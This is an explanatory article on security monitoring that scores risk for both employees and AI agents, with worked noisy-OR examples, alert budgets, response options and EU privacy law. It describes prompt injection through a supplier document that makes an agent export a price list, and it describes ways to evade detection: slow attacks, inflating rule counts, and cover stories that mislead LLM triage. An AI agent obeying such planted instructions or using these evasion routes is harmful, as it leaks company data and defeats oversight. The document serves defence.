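A list of rules can miss an attack because nobody anticipated a combination of signals. For example, the manager's new laptop and her agent's export might each raise a weak signal, with no rule covering the pair. Combined scoring can catch such an attack because it adds up the evidence, even if nobody listed the combination in advance. Canale tested this by planting sets of three faint anomalies on single entities, and combined scoring detected most of them.

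A list can also miss an attack that raises no signal, and combined scoring does not help then because there is nothing to add up. In Canale's simulation, every design that kept false alarms within the analysts' limit missed the large data thefts that showed up in only one log, such as reads of entire database tables. Canale then added baselines for the volume of data read or copied, including one for each combination of account, table and hour of the day. With these, the system found 29 of the 39 thefts with no extra false alarms. Because Canale designed the fix after seeing the gap, the result shows that a missing detector caused it, but not that the same baselines would catch other thefts.

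A careful thief could avoid detection in the same way. The thief might use the manager's session on the manager's own laptop, ask her agent for its usual supplier report, let it save the file in the usual folder and read the prices on the screen. A planted instruction that only changed which supplier the agent recommended could also go undetected, because the agent would use its normal tools and data and only the content of the report would be wrong. Detecting that would require checking the report or the document that contained the instruction.

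Exceptions can turn the first kind of miss into the second. If a company exempts an agent's exports from a rule, those exports no longer produce a signal, so a risk score cannot combine them with the manager's new laptop. To reduce false alarms from its agents without losing this evidence, the company can keep the match as a weak signal that adds to the score but does not raise an alert. Sophos already has silent rules that record activity without blocking it, and Elastic has "building block" rules that record when an AI tool starts another program.

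## Combining weak signals into one risk score

A rule match that adds to a risk score without raising an alert is useful only if it adds the right amount. If the purchasing manager's new laptop adds too much, analysts will get an alert about every new laptop, but if it adds too little, it won't affect whether they get an alert when her agent exports the price list an hour later.

Most of the method below comes from Canale. The formulas also work for AI agents, but Canale did not test the settings on them. All the worked examples, including their scores and firing rates, are invented.

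### Addition, noisy-OR and trained models

The simplest method is to add the signals' scores together. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice that spread among users of Splunk's SIEM. The software gives each alert a risk score and notifies analysts when the total for a person or machine over a set period, such as 24 hours, crosses a threshold. The sum is easy to check, but repeated weak signals can add up to a high score. An agent that triggers a trivial signal worth 0.01 seventy times in a day reaches 0.7, the same score as an entity with one very strong signal.

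Canale uses a formula called noisy-OR instead:

r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The r on the right is the entity's risk before the signal arrives, w is the weight of the new signal, and the r on the left is the updated risk. Each signal closes a fraction w of the gap between the current risk and 1, so the score can never pass 1. Three signals of 0.3 take the score to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66, where addition would give 0.90. Noisy-OR slows the build-up of trivial signals but doesn't stop it. The seventy signals worth 0.01 give 0.51, and 120 of them would give 0.70. In Canale's tests, switching from addition to noisy-OR helped much less than the rarity weights described below.

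A company can also train a model on past signals whose outcomes it knows. A simple type, logistic regression, adds up evidence too, but it learns the amounts from examples. Suppose it learns a starting value of −6, then 1.5 for a new laptop, 2.5 for an unusual export, and a further 1.5 when both occur on linked accounts. It converts the total, x, into an estimate between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

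The laptop alone gives 1%, the export alone 3%, and the two together 38%. Noisy-OR has no equivalent of the extra 1.5, because it gives each signal the same weight whatever else has happened.

Canale's trained model found more attacks than the hand-set formulas within the same limit on false alarms. But it learned from simulated periods in which every attack had a label. A model built from a company's own history would learn mostly about people. The company could stage attacks on its agents to supply the missing examples, but would have to repeat them whenever the agents changed much. An analyst can check a noisy-OR score with a calculator, and for now noisy-OR is the more practical way to score both people and agents.

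### Giving rare signals more weight

A signal from a rule that fires hundreds of times a day should usually count for less than one from a rule that fires twice a week. Canale recommends this weight:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the signal's own score, from 0 to 1, and f is how many times a day its rule fires. A signal keeps half its score if its rule fires ten times a day, and a tenth if it fires 90 times.

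Canale also tried a version that replaces f/10 with log(1 + f), but it produced many more false alarms. The table shows both versions for a signal with a score of 0.8, using natural logarithms.

| Firings a day | Weight with f/10 | Weight with log(1 + f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The recommended formula reduces the weight of rules that rarely fire by less, and the weight of rules that fire often by much more. This suits a system with many agents, where a few noisy rules can produce most of the signals.

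Because f is a total for the whole company, it grows with the company. If the workforce grows tenfold and a rule fires 20 times a day instead of 2, the same signal falls from 0.67 to 0.27, although the event is no more common for the person concerned. The weight therefore reflects the analysts' workload as well as how unusual the event is.

Rarity alone is a poor way to rank alerts. Uetz and colleagues tested five ranking methods on eight datasets from one company's live network and four test environments. They measured each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. Ranking by rarity alone averaged between 0.31 and 0.48, depending on the time window.

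This result contradicts Canale's method less than it seems to. In one of the data sets, the attack caused 98% of the alerts, so the rules it triggered were the common ones. Canale also multiplies rarity by the signal's own score, whereas the test used rarity alone. But the result does expose a risk. If f includes today's firings, an attack that triggers a rule 100 times can raise f from 2 to 102 and cut the weight of its own signals from 0.67 to 0.07. Taking f from earlier days is safer.

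### When a score becomes an alert

In Canale's system, an entity's risk score halves every six hours if nothing new happens. A score of 0.67 at nine in the morning falls to 0.33 by three in the afternoon and 0.04 by nine the next morning. Without this decay, anyone who worked at the company long enough would look dangerous.

The decay also helps a thief who acts slowly avoid detection. A thief who causes a signal with a weight of 0.40 every 24 hours never gets a score above 0.42, because almost all of the previous day's risk has decayed. A longer half-life would catch more of these attacks, but Canale found that it let harmless signals accumulate faster than evidence of attacks, and recommends a separate detector for slow attacks.

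An entity raises an alert when its risk reaches 0.7 and it also meets one of two conditions:

- at least two different signals contributed to the risk
- one signal has a weight of 0.5 or more by itself.

The extra condition stops a single weak rule from triggering an alert by firing repeatedly. If one rule with a weight of 0.3 fires four times in quick succession, the score reaches 0.76, but the system raises no alert because every signal came from the same weak rule.

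Two other studies support asking for different kinds of evidence. Uetz and colleagues tested five methods, and the best one counted how many different rules fired for the same machine or network address within about an hour. Its average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.72 for ranking by the severity that a rule's author had assigned. A weighted combination of all five methods reached 0.92 on data not used to set the weights. Uetz and colleagues couldn't group alerts by person because most records had no username, so their study is only weak evidence about linking people to agents.

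In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) simulated companies with eight malicious insiders each. Their software confirmed an alert only when several kinds of evidence agreed. It confirmed 0.2 false alarms per run, compared with 33.7 and 49.3 for two versions without that requirement. However, confirmation took longer, and this delay matters more with agents because an agent can finish an export before a second kind of evidence appears.

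Later evidence can also change how an earlier signal looks. When Uetz and colleagues limited their count of nearby alerts to those that came before, average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.70. A live system doesn't have the later alerts at first, but it can move an item up the queue when they arrive. This is especially important in Canale's design, where an entity that has raised an alert raises no new ones for six hours. If new signals do not update the open alert, an intruder could trigger a harmless one and then work unnoticed for the rest of that period.

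### Example one: the manager and her agent

Suppose the agent's export has a score of 0.8 and its rule fires twice a day. The export's weight is then 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67. If the manager's new laptop has a score of 0.6 and its rule fires five times a day, the laptop's weight is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.40.

If the company scores people and agents separately, the agent scores 0.67 and the manager scores 0.40. Neither reaches the alert threshold of 0.7, so there is no alert.

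Canale's linked design also adds 40% of a signal's weight to each neighbour in the entity graph. The agent therefore receives 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 from the manager's laptop:

1 − (1 − 0.67)(1 − 0.16) = 0.72

That is enough for an alert, and the export's weight of 0.67 meets the extra condition. The export also counts toward the manager's score with a weight of 0.27, which raises her score to 0.56.

A third design treats the manager and her agent as a single profile, and both signals count in full:

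1 − (1 − 0.67)(1 − 0.40) = 0.80

| Design | Manager's score | Agent's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored apart | 0.40 | 0.67 | No alert |
| Linked, passing on 40% | 0.56 | 0.72 | Alert about the agent |
| One merged profile | 0.80 (shared) | 0.80 (shared) | Alert about the shared profile |

These results assume that both signals arrive at about the same time. With a six-hour half-life, the gap between them matters, and so does their order:

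| Timing | Linked design, agent's score | Merged profile |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Laptop, then export one hour later | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Laptop, then export six hours later | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Export, then laptop six hours later | 0.44 | 0.60 |

When the export comes first, its score falls from 0.67 to 0.33 by the time the laptop appears, so even the merged profile reaches only 0.60 and raises no alert. When the laptop comes first, its weaker signal decays instead, and the merged profile still raises an alert at 0.73.

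The linked design allows less delay. It raises an alert if the export follows the laptop within about four hours, but if the export comes first, the laptop has to follow within 19 minutes. An attack could easily start with the export. A planted instruction might make the agent leak files that include the manager's password, and a thief might sign in with it that evening. A company that cares about such attacks could set a longer memory for links between a person and their own agent than for everything else, but it would get more false alarms.

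The merged profile catches more, but the linked design is a better default. An analyst can see from its scores, 0.72 for the agent and 0.56 for the manager, that most of the evidence concerns the agent. It also does less harm when a link is wrong. If the agent really worked for a colleague, a merged profile would put the full 0.67 on the manager's record, while the linked design would add 0.27.

The 40% figure is a judgement. Canale found that passing on 20% or 60% instead made little difference overall, but the choice does matter in borderline cases. At 20%, the agent in this example reaches only 0.69, which is too low to trigger an alert.

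### Example two: one rule, two populations

Shared scoring can also make detection worse. Take a rule for activity at night, which fires twice a day on people and 400 times a day on agents. A person's night-time signal has a score of 0.8. If the company counts firings for people alone, f is 2:

w = 0.8 / (1 + 2/10) = 0.67

If it counts them over people and agents together, f is 402:

w = 0.8 / (1 + 402/10) = 0.02

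The manager's account has not changed its behaviour, but the night-time signal has lost almost all its weight. Together with a new laptop at 0.40, the signal would raise her score to 0.80 under separate counts and 0.41 under the shared count. At a weight of 0.02, it would take more than 60 night-time signals to reach 0.7, and even those would not raise an alert, because they would all come from one weak rule.

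This could happen without anyone changing a rule. A company introduces a few hundred agents, the night-time count rises, and its software becomes worse at detecting stolen employee accounts. Canale measured a similar effect with a rule for programs that nobody at the company had run before. When staff installed 300 harmless new programs a day, recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

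Each population therefore needs its own firing counts, even when they all share the formula, the threshold and the queue. For agents, the night-time signal would still have a weight of 0.02, which is right if most of them run on schedules. Agents that only respond to people during the day may need a separate count.

There are a few traps in keeping these counts:

- **New groups:** a group with no history has an f of 0, so every signal about it gets full weight. On the day a company launches a new type of agent, its first signals could flood the queue. The company can use the count of a similar group until the new one has a record.
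- **Noisy individuals:** one agent stuck in a loop can trigger a rule 400 times and devalue it for all the others. An intruder could do the same on purpose. Counting each agent at most once a day for each rule prevents both.
- **Delegated access:** if the log shows only the manager's name when her agent works at night, the agent's 400 firings go into the count for people. Separate counts are then separate in name only.

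### Signals with a common cause

Noisy-OR gives the chance that at least one signal indicates a real attack. If each signal has its own chance w of doing so, and the signals are independent, the result is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − w) terms. Independence means that one signal doesn't make another more likely, except through an attack, and this is often untrue in a workplace.

The numbers from example one show how much this can matter. Imagine 200 managers with one agent each. The laptop rule fires five times a day and the export rule twice, so on any day a given manager has a 2.5% chance of the first signal and her agent has a 1% chance of the second. If the two are independent, both occur for the same pair by chance about once every 20 days:

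200 × 0.025 × 0.01 = 0.05 a day

But people who get a new laptop may well ask their agents to copy files to it. If one new laptop in five leads to an unusual export, there is an innocent pair every day. False alarms become 20 times as common, though the scores and rules are the same.

A single action can also trigger several rules. The export might match one rule for a new destination, one for an unusual volume and one for the first use of an export tool. If each rule has a weight of 0.40, that one action brings the score to 0.78. The condition about different signals does not prevent this, because three different rules fired. One of Canale's variants counted agreement between independent detectors instead of between rules, and it raised far fewer false alarms than ordinary noisy-OR. A simpler remedy is to count only the strongest signal from each event.

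Agents with delegated access add another form of double counting. The file store may log an export under the manager's name while the agent platform logs the same export under the agent's. If each record adds a signal weighted 0.50, a merged profile reaches 0.75 and raises an alert for a single export. The software can avoid this if both records carry the same event or token number.

Faults in shared systems have a similar effect on a larger scale. If the company's login service fails for ten minutes, hundreds of agents may be refused access at once. Each agent's score rises separately, even though the refusals all have the same harmless cause. An analyst needs to see them as one incident.

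### People and accounts with many links

Risk that passes along links adds up, and some people and accounts have a great many of them. Suppose the purchasing manager becomes responsible for 20 agents. One afternoon, each produces a harmless signal with a weight of 0.20 and passes 40% of it, or 0.08, to her:

1 − (1 − 0.08)^20 = 0.81

Her score is above the alert level even though she hasn't done anything. In Canale's design, an entity can raise an alert only if at least one signal concerns it directly, so she won't raise one until her own account produces a signal. A mistyped password could be enough.

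Canale's limit of 150 neighbours for passing on risk would not help her, because 20 neighbours is far below it. Lowering the limit for everyone would cut off useful links. Canale found that a limit of 50 reduced false alarms but missed more attacks.

For links between people and agents, passing on only the strongest recent signal from a person's agents would be more sensible. The manager would then receive 0.08 in total, however many agents she had. This would miss an attack that spread faint traces over all 20 agents, so a separate rule could count how many of one person's agents behave unusually on the same day.

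The type of link should matter too. Canale's system passes on 40% whatever the relationship, but a company could pass on much less when the manager only sponsors the agent than when the agent acted for her in the same session.

### Why 0.72 does not mean a 72% chance

Someone chose the signal scores, the 10 in the rarity formula, the 40% and the half-life because they gave useful results. The weights are not measured chances of an attack, so a score of 0.72 does not mean a 72% chance of one, even though noisy-OR borrows its formula from probability theory.

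Noisy-OR also lacks a starting estimate of how common attacks are. One signal with a weight of 0.67 takes an entity from 0 to 0.67, whether the company suffers an attack every week or once in ten years. Uppuluri, Noushad and Kumar (2026), in *A Consensus-Bayesian Framework for Detecting Malicious Activity in Enterprise Directory Access Graphs*, use a different update that includes such an estimate:

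new p = Lp / (Lp + (1 − L)(1 − p))

Here p is the estimated chance of malicious behaviour before the new evidence, and L is the strength of that evidence. If p starts at 0.001 and L is 0.67, the new estimate is about 0.002, compared with 0.67 under noisy-OR for the same evidence. Uppuluri and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data. Its output is also only as good as the starting estimate, which would be mostly guesswork for attacks through agents.

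The score can rank alerts. Squaring every score would turn 0.80 into 0.64 and 0.72 into 0.52, but the first alert would still rank above the second. Uetz and colleagues drop the fixed threshold, so analysts work down the list until they run out of time.

Canale checked how far the scores were from real probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where an attack counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0. The rarity-weighted scores got 0.24. Scoring every alert 0.5 would give 0.25, so the rarity-weighted scores were almost worthless as probabilities. Linked scoring with better-tuned rules got 0.10, but the simulation had about 35 attacks a day in a company of 200 people. The same scores would exaggerate the danger much more in a real company with far fewer attacks.

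When people and agents share one alert queue, a given score should mean the same likelihood of a real threat for both. Suppose that, over a year, 15% of alerts about people with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 turn out to be real, compared with 3% of those about agents. The score may still rank each group correctly on its own while putting many agents too high in the shared queue. A company can check this by comparing past scores with analysts' verdicts, separately for people and agents. Until it has enough verdicts, it should be careful about triggering automatic actions at a given score, such as suspending an agent at 0.9.

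### The hybrid design

Some events should not go through a score. Suppose a rule detects a program that loads code into the operating system kernel. Its signal has a score of 0.9, but harmless maintenance triggers it ten times a day, so its weight is 0.45 and it can't raise an alert by itself. The rarity formula accounts for how often a rule fires but not for how much damage the event can do.

Canale's hybrid design avoids this by sending severe rule matches straight to analysts and scoring everything behavioural together. For a company with both people and agents, it could work like this:

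1. The software checks each event against a short list of severe rules. A match goes to an analyst at once, along with the names of the linked person and agent.
2. Every other signal gets a weight based on how often its rule fires for that population.
3. Noisy-OR adds the weight to the entity's risk, which halves every six hours.
4. Part of the weight passes to the linked person or agent.
5. An entity that reaches 0.7 and meets the extra condition raises an alert, which lists the signals and how much each contributed.

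A rule belongs on the severe list if one event can do serious damage, few innocent explanations exist, and waiting for a second signal would be too risky. The list can differ between people and agents even though they share a queue. An export to an outside folder is a weak signal for a manager who regularly deals with suppliers, but it may be severe for an agent that only has reason to write to one internal folder.

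Each severe rule also needs a limit on how many alerts it may raise, because its alerts bypass the score. Canale tried sending a malware classifier's verdicts directly to analysts. This worked well until the company's harmless software was built with unfamiliar development tools, and the system then raised up to 582 false alarms a day. If a severe rule exceeds its limit, the software can count its alerts toward the score instead of sending them directly to analysts until someone finds out why.

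A severe match should also raise the risk scores of linked accounts somewhat, so that analysts notice when a serious signal about an agent is soon followed by a weak one about its manager. The software should add the weak signal to the open alert instead of creating another.

The hybrid design treats the price list export differently depending on whether the IT department has listed the folders that the agent may write to. If it has, the export matches a severe rule and reaches an analyst within moments, with the manager's new laptop shown beside it. If it has not, the export is a signal with a weight of 0.67, and whether anyone looks at it depends on the signal from the laptop.

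## Alert limits, investigation and response for people and agents

An alert about the price list export joins a queue that analysts may not have time to finish. A security team's alert budget is the number of false alarms it can examine each day. AI agents can use up most of that budget even if each agent causes no more false alarms than an employee.

### How agents crowd a shared queue

Suppose a company has 200 people and 1,000 agents, and each triggers 0.02 false alarms a day, or one every 50 days. The people trigger 4 a day and the agents trigger 20, so agents account for 83% of the false alarms.

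Suppose analysts work down a single ranking of alerts and have time for ten false alarms a day, the limit Canale used. A thief has stolen an employee's account, and the resulting alert scores higher than 40% of false alarms. Before the company had agents, it had 4 false alarms a day. About 2.4 of them (60%) ranked above the theft, so analysts would have read the alert. With agents, there are 24 false alarms a day and 14.4 rank above the theft, so analysts run out of time before reaching it, even though the theft and the employee's baseline are unchanged. Canale found a similar effect in simulation, where making the company ten times larger roughly halved the share of attacks found within the limit.

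The company could instead give each population a quota, say four places for people and six for agents. Analysts would then read the alert about the stolen account, but they could miss an attack on an agent that the single ranking would have caught:

| Real attack | One ranking, ten places | Quotas of four and six |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen employee account, scores above 40% of false alarms | 14.4 false alarms above it: missed | 2.4 above it: found |
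| Hijacked agent, scores above 65% of false alarms | 8.4 above it: found | 7 above it: missed |

A quota protects against errors in risk scores, which are not accurate probabilities. If they were, and all attacks did equal harm, a single ranking would find the most attacks on average, and any quota that changed the order would find fewer. A quota also limits the damage from a flood of alerts, because an intruder who makes agents misbehave as a distraction can't push employees' alerts out of the queue. Canale similarly recommends a separate budget for each detector added to an existing system.

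Strict quotas waste places on quiet days. If people produce only one alert, three of their four places are free, and agents should get them. Analysts would then read nine agent alerts and reach the hijacked agent, which is eighth on the agent list. The best arrangement for most companies is therefore a guaranteed minimum for each population, with unused places open to either. The company can adjust the minimums as analysts reach more verdicts. If, among the lowest-ranked alerts they read, one in 50 about people is real compared with one in 200 about agents, people should get another place.

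It also makes more sense to budget in hours than in alerts, because some alerts can take much longer to investigate than others. An alert about a person might take 40 minutes because the analyst has to reach someone by phone, while one about an agent might take five. The four false alarms about people would then take 160 minutes and the 20 about agents would take 100, so agents would cause 83% of the false alarms but 38% of the time spent on them.

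Grouping related alerts also saves time. Canale's recommended system, which passes risk between linked entities, opened 4.3 case files for every attack it detected, compared with 2.2 for scoring without those links. Canale suggests merging the files of connected entities but does not implement this. Alerts about the purchasing manager and her agent should be one item in the queue and count once against the budget.

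### Investigating with one timeline

A combined timeline helps most when the evidence about the person and the evidence about the agent suggest different explanations. Suppose the logs contain these events:

| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Sign-in log | The manager's account signs in from an unfamiliar laptop |
| 14:20 | Contract system | The account opens contracts of a supplier she does not handle |
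| 15:02 | Agent log | The manager's session asks the agent for its usual supplier report |
| 15:03 | Agent log | The agent opens a document that a supplier sent that morning |
| 15:04 | File store | The agent exports the full price list to an outside folder |

The first two events suggest a thief. The other three suggest a planted instruction, because nobody asked for the export, which came just after the agent read a document from outside. An analyst who saw only the agent's records might remove the document and close the case without learning about the laptop. One who saw only the manager's records might suspect her of preparing to leave with the contracts. An analyst who saw all five events would know to examine the document and to call the manager, using the number in the staff directory in case someone else controls her account.

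If the request at 15:02 had been for the price list and had specified the outside folder, the document would matter much less, and the main question would be who was using the laptop.

A timeline like this depends on detailed agent logs. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), which describes Google's planned access controls, lists prompts, plans and tool calls among the records such a system can collect. It also calls for an industry standard that would tie every agent action to a specific agent, a controlling user and a task. The task matters when an agent handles several requests at once, because the time alone may not show which request led to the export.

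Analysts need different knowledge to interpret each half of the timeline. For the manager's half, they need to know what purchasing managers do, how to ask about odd behaviour without accusing anyone, and when to involve a lawyer. For the agent's half, they need to recognise planted instructions, understand permissions, tool calls and model versions, and check the agent's explanation against other logs. Few analysts will have all these skills. A company can have one analyst lead each case and call in a specialist, which is cheaper than training everyone and keeps one person responsible for the whole explanation.

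Companies increasingly use language models to sort alerts before an analyst sees them, which is risky when the evidence contains a lot of free text. In Canale's tests, models closed about 90% of the false alarms but also removed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. Attackers could increase these losses with a plausible cover story, such as a claim that a team had authorised a program for an urgent repair. An agent's log has many places for such a story, including its prompts and the documents it reads. Canale's recommended system therefore has the riskiest alerts bypass the model and go straight to analysts. In the first three simulations of that system, the model removed none of the 25 detected attacks it could have removed, but in three new simulations it removed four.

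### Stopping an agent

A company can suspend an agent within seconds, without first reviewing whether this is fair to the agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends revoking a suspect agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing connections and freezing its work queue. Investigators should also preserve its logs, conversation history and memory. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspending an agent instead of deleting it preserves its records and makes it easier to restore if it turns out to be harmless.

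Even so, the study considers revoking an agent's access harder than removing a departing employee's, partly because there are so many possible reasons to do it. They include a changed prompt, a leaked credential, a removed tool and corrupted memory. Suspension also leaves some things untouched:

- **Requests already sent:** cancelling a credential does not cancel a request that another service has accepted, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). Nor can it recall information that someone has already received.
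- **Helper agents:** they may keep running on credentials of their own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it.
- **Stored state:** *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an earlier version may leave harmful material in caches or in other agents that inherited it. It advises isolating the agent and recording what came from it before deleting anything.

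Suspension also stops useful work. If C is the cost of interrupting harmless work and H is the loss that a timely stop would prevent, suspension is worthwhile when the chance of an attack, p, is high enough:

p > C / (H + C)

Suppose stopping the supplier-report agent costs €500 and a leak would cost €50,000. Suspending the agent then makes sense if the chance of a leak is above about 1%. If interrupting a payments agent costs €20,000, the chance would have to be above 29%. The company should therefore set a separate threshold for each type of agent, and it can't simply treat the risk score as the probability of a leak.

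Microsoft provides a policy that automatically blocks agent identities it rates as high risk. Administrators can also write their own policies, and Microsoft advises running these in report-only mode first. If no policy acts on the rating, a flagged agent can keep its access indefinitely.

Canale compared automatic responses with human review of every alert. Human review contained more attacks (32 instead of 17), but it took longer (a median of 28.7 minutes instead of 8.9) and required 76 reviews a day instead of 6. Of the 16 automatic actions a day, two affected harmless activity. That error rate may be tolerable for report-writing agents that restart easily, but it would be hard to defend for employees. The agent's export of the price list took only a minute or two from the first suspicious step, too fast for either approach, so only a block set in advance could have stopped it.

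### Responding to a person

Security staff can also end an employee's session at once. This is a reasonable precaution when someone may have stolen her account, and it doesn't imply that she did anything wrong. A decision to discipline her needs to involve her manager, human resources and legal staff, and she should be able to see the main evidence and explain it. In his SC Media column, Nahum says an insider-risk programme needs this cooperation between departments.

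When an agent has delegated access, one person should decide how to respond to both the agent and the employee it acts for, even if the company has separate teams for each. If the company suspends only the agent, a thief can still use the manager's stolen session. If it ends only her session, a planted instruction may stay in the agent's memory until she signs in again.

Valente and Zalewski describe a response that starts by questioning the user. In their example, a salesperson's agent tries to open a confidential strategy document unrelated to the salesperson's accounts. The system asks the salesperson to confirm that the request was intentional and then to get approval from the team that owns the document. When the salesperson fails to do this and the results of further analysis look suspicious, the system restricts their access. Security staff may interview the user and their manager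 before lifting some restrictions.

The confirmation step helps against planted instructions because the person can say they never asked for the document. A thief would click "yes", so the system also needs proof of identity, such as a touch on a physical security key. Valente and Zalewski expect software to make nearly all decisions to restrict access. They do not report how often those decisions would be wrong, which matters a great deal when the restricted user is an employee.

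### Who answers for the agent's act?

An agent has no legal responsibility of its own under European data protection law. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, regards an agent as a technical means of handling data, and the organisation that deploys it and decides its purpose remains responsible. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* also treats the agent's level of autonomy as that organisation's design decision. If the exported price list contains personal details of the supplier's staff, the company can't avoid responsibility by saying that the agent acted on its own.

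Within the company, responsibility depends on how the export came about:

- If the manager asked for it, she should answer for it as if she had exported the file by hand.
- If a thief used her session, she is a victim, and the company has to find out how the thief got in.
- If a document contained a planted instruction, the main questions are for whoever let the agent both read outside documents and export files freely.
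- If she asked for an ordinary report and the agent misunderstood, its sponsor and the team that set its permissions should explain why it could export the list.

With delegated access, the manager's name may appear in the log in all four cases. That is a reason to ask her about the export, but not enough to blame her.

### The law on monitoring employees

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to security monitoring when the data relates to an identifiable person. The employer needs a legal basis, must limit the data to what is necessary and must respect employees' rights, including the right to access their data. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Automatically suspending an agent at a risk score of 0.9 is therefore much easier to justify than automatically dismissing an employee at the same score.

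In some countries, employers also need the agreement of a works council, an elected body that represents employees. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) explains that German employers must reach agreement with the council before they introduce AI capable of monitoring staff. Otherwise, the council can ask a court to stop the rollout or suspend a system already in use. Germany's governing coalition has proposed reforms, so these rules may change.

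CMS's *If a required works agreement is missing* (2026) reports that Austria's data protection authority banned an employer from using a staff feedback tool until it had a valid works agreement. The authority held that using the tool without the required agreement was itself a breach of the GDPR, and that the employer's legitimate interests could not justify it. The decision is final, but higher courts have not tested its reasoning, and the tool was not security software.

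According to the National Law Review, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a works agreement cannot legitimise data processing that the GDPR prohibits. An employer may therefore need both the works council's agreement and a sound basis under the GDPR for monitoring.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including some used in employment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and delayed most of these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The delayed duties include the requirement that employers tell affected employees and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The delay does not affect the GDPR or the rights of works councils.

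Behavioural analytics will not always be high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the Act's high-risk category does not include every AI system used in employment. But the Act lists systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An employer could argue that software for finding stolen accounts has a different purpose, but that argument is weaker if managers also use its scores in performance reviews.

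### When agent logs contain people's requests

Monitoring an employee's agent can become a way of monitoring the employee. The manager may ask her agent to prepare a supplier report, but also to draft a complaint about her boss or rearrange her week around a hospital appointment. A log of those prompts can reveal more about her than a list of the files she opened.

The AEPD says logs can protect privacy by making an agent's actions traceable, but warns that they can become "hyper-surveillance" when they record more about users than privacy and security require. Other risks include reusing the logs for another purpose, such as adjusting a language model, and collecting information about people unconnected with the task. The company must be able to meet requests to see, correct or delete the personal data an agent stores.

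The works council may also have a say. The law firm Freshfields discusses a Hamburg court decision about ChatGPT and concludes that the council is likely to have a right to joint decision-making if the employer can see which employees use an AI system and how. An agent monitoring product that records who made each request lets the employer see this, even if the company doesn't call it employee monitoring.

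Microsoft says that its insider-risk product, Purview, protects privacy by replacing users' names with pseudonyms by default, limiting access by role and keeping audit logs. Most of Purview's policies for people also start evaluating someone only after a triggering event, such as a resignation or a serious data leak alert. But the policy for risky agents is on by default and reacts to risky prompts, so it can examine what an employee asked an agent even if no policy for people would cover that employee yet.

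Pseudonyms give limited protection when the text of a prompt identifies its author. A safer design scores agents on their tools, destinations and data volumes, and keeps prompts locked until an alert gives an investigator a reason to open them. This would miss some planted instructions that scanning every prompt could find. A company could have software scan the prompts without letting staff read them, but the scan would still process personal data, so data protection law would still apply.

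Links between people and agents can expose private information too. Some Purview policies start scoring employees after a poor performance review or a demotion. If a poor review raised the manager's risk score and a combined system passed part of that score to her agent, an alert that listed every contributing signal would reveal the review to the agent's analysts. The alert can show how much risk came from the linked person while hiding personnel details from anyone who doesn't need them.

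### Separate handling or a label

Most of these differences do not require a second detection system. The table shows which ones need separate rules or procedures and which need only a label on a shared alert.

| Difference | What it requires | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce more alerts | Separate minimum quotas | Agents could otherwise crowd out alerts about people |
| Evidence comes from different logs | A label | The analyst needs all of it in one timeline |
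| The agent used a person's permissions | A label naming both | The same investigation has to cover both |
| An agent can be restarted or rolled back | Separate rules for automatic action | A mistaken suspension harms a person more |
| An employee may face discipline | A separate procedure | She has rights that an agent does not |
| Personnel records affect a score | Separate access to the reasons | Agent specialists rarely need them |
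| An agent log contains people's requests | A label and the privacy rules for people | The duties depend on the data, whatever the alert is about |

A case's label, agent or employee, should be able to change during an investigation. An analyst may start by examining a suspicious export by an agent and then need to find out whether the manager ordered it. The company should then follow its procedure for employees, including limits on who can read the case. It should also decide in advance what evidence an analyst may collect before the switch. Otherwise, staff could search an employee's requests under the looser rules for agents and involve human resources only after they had found something.
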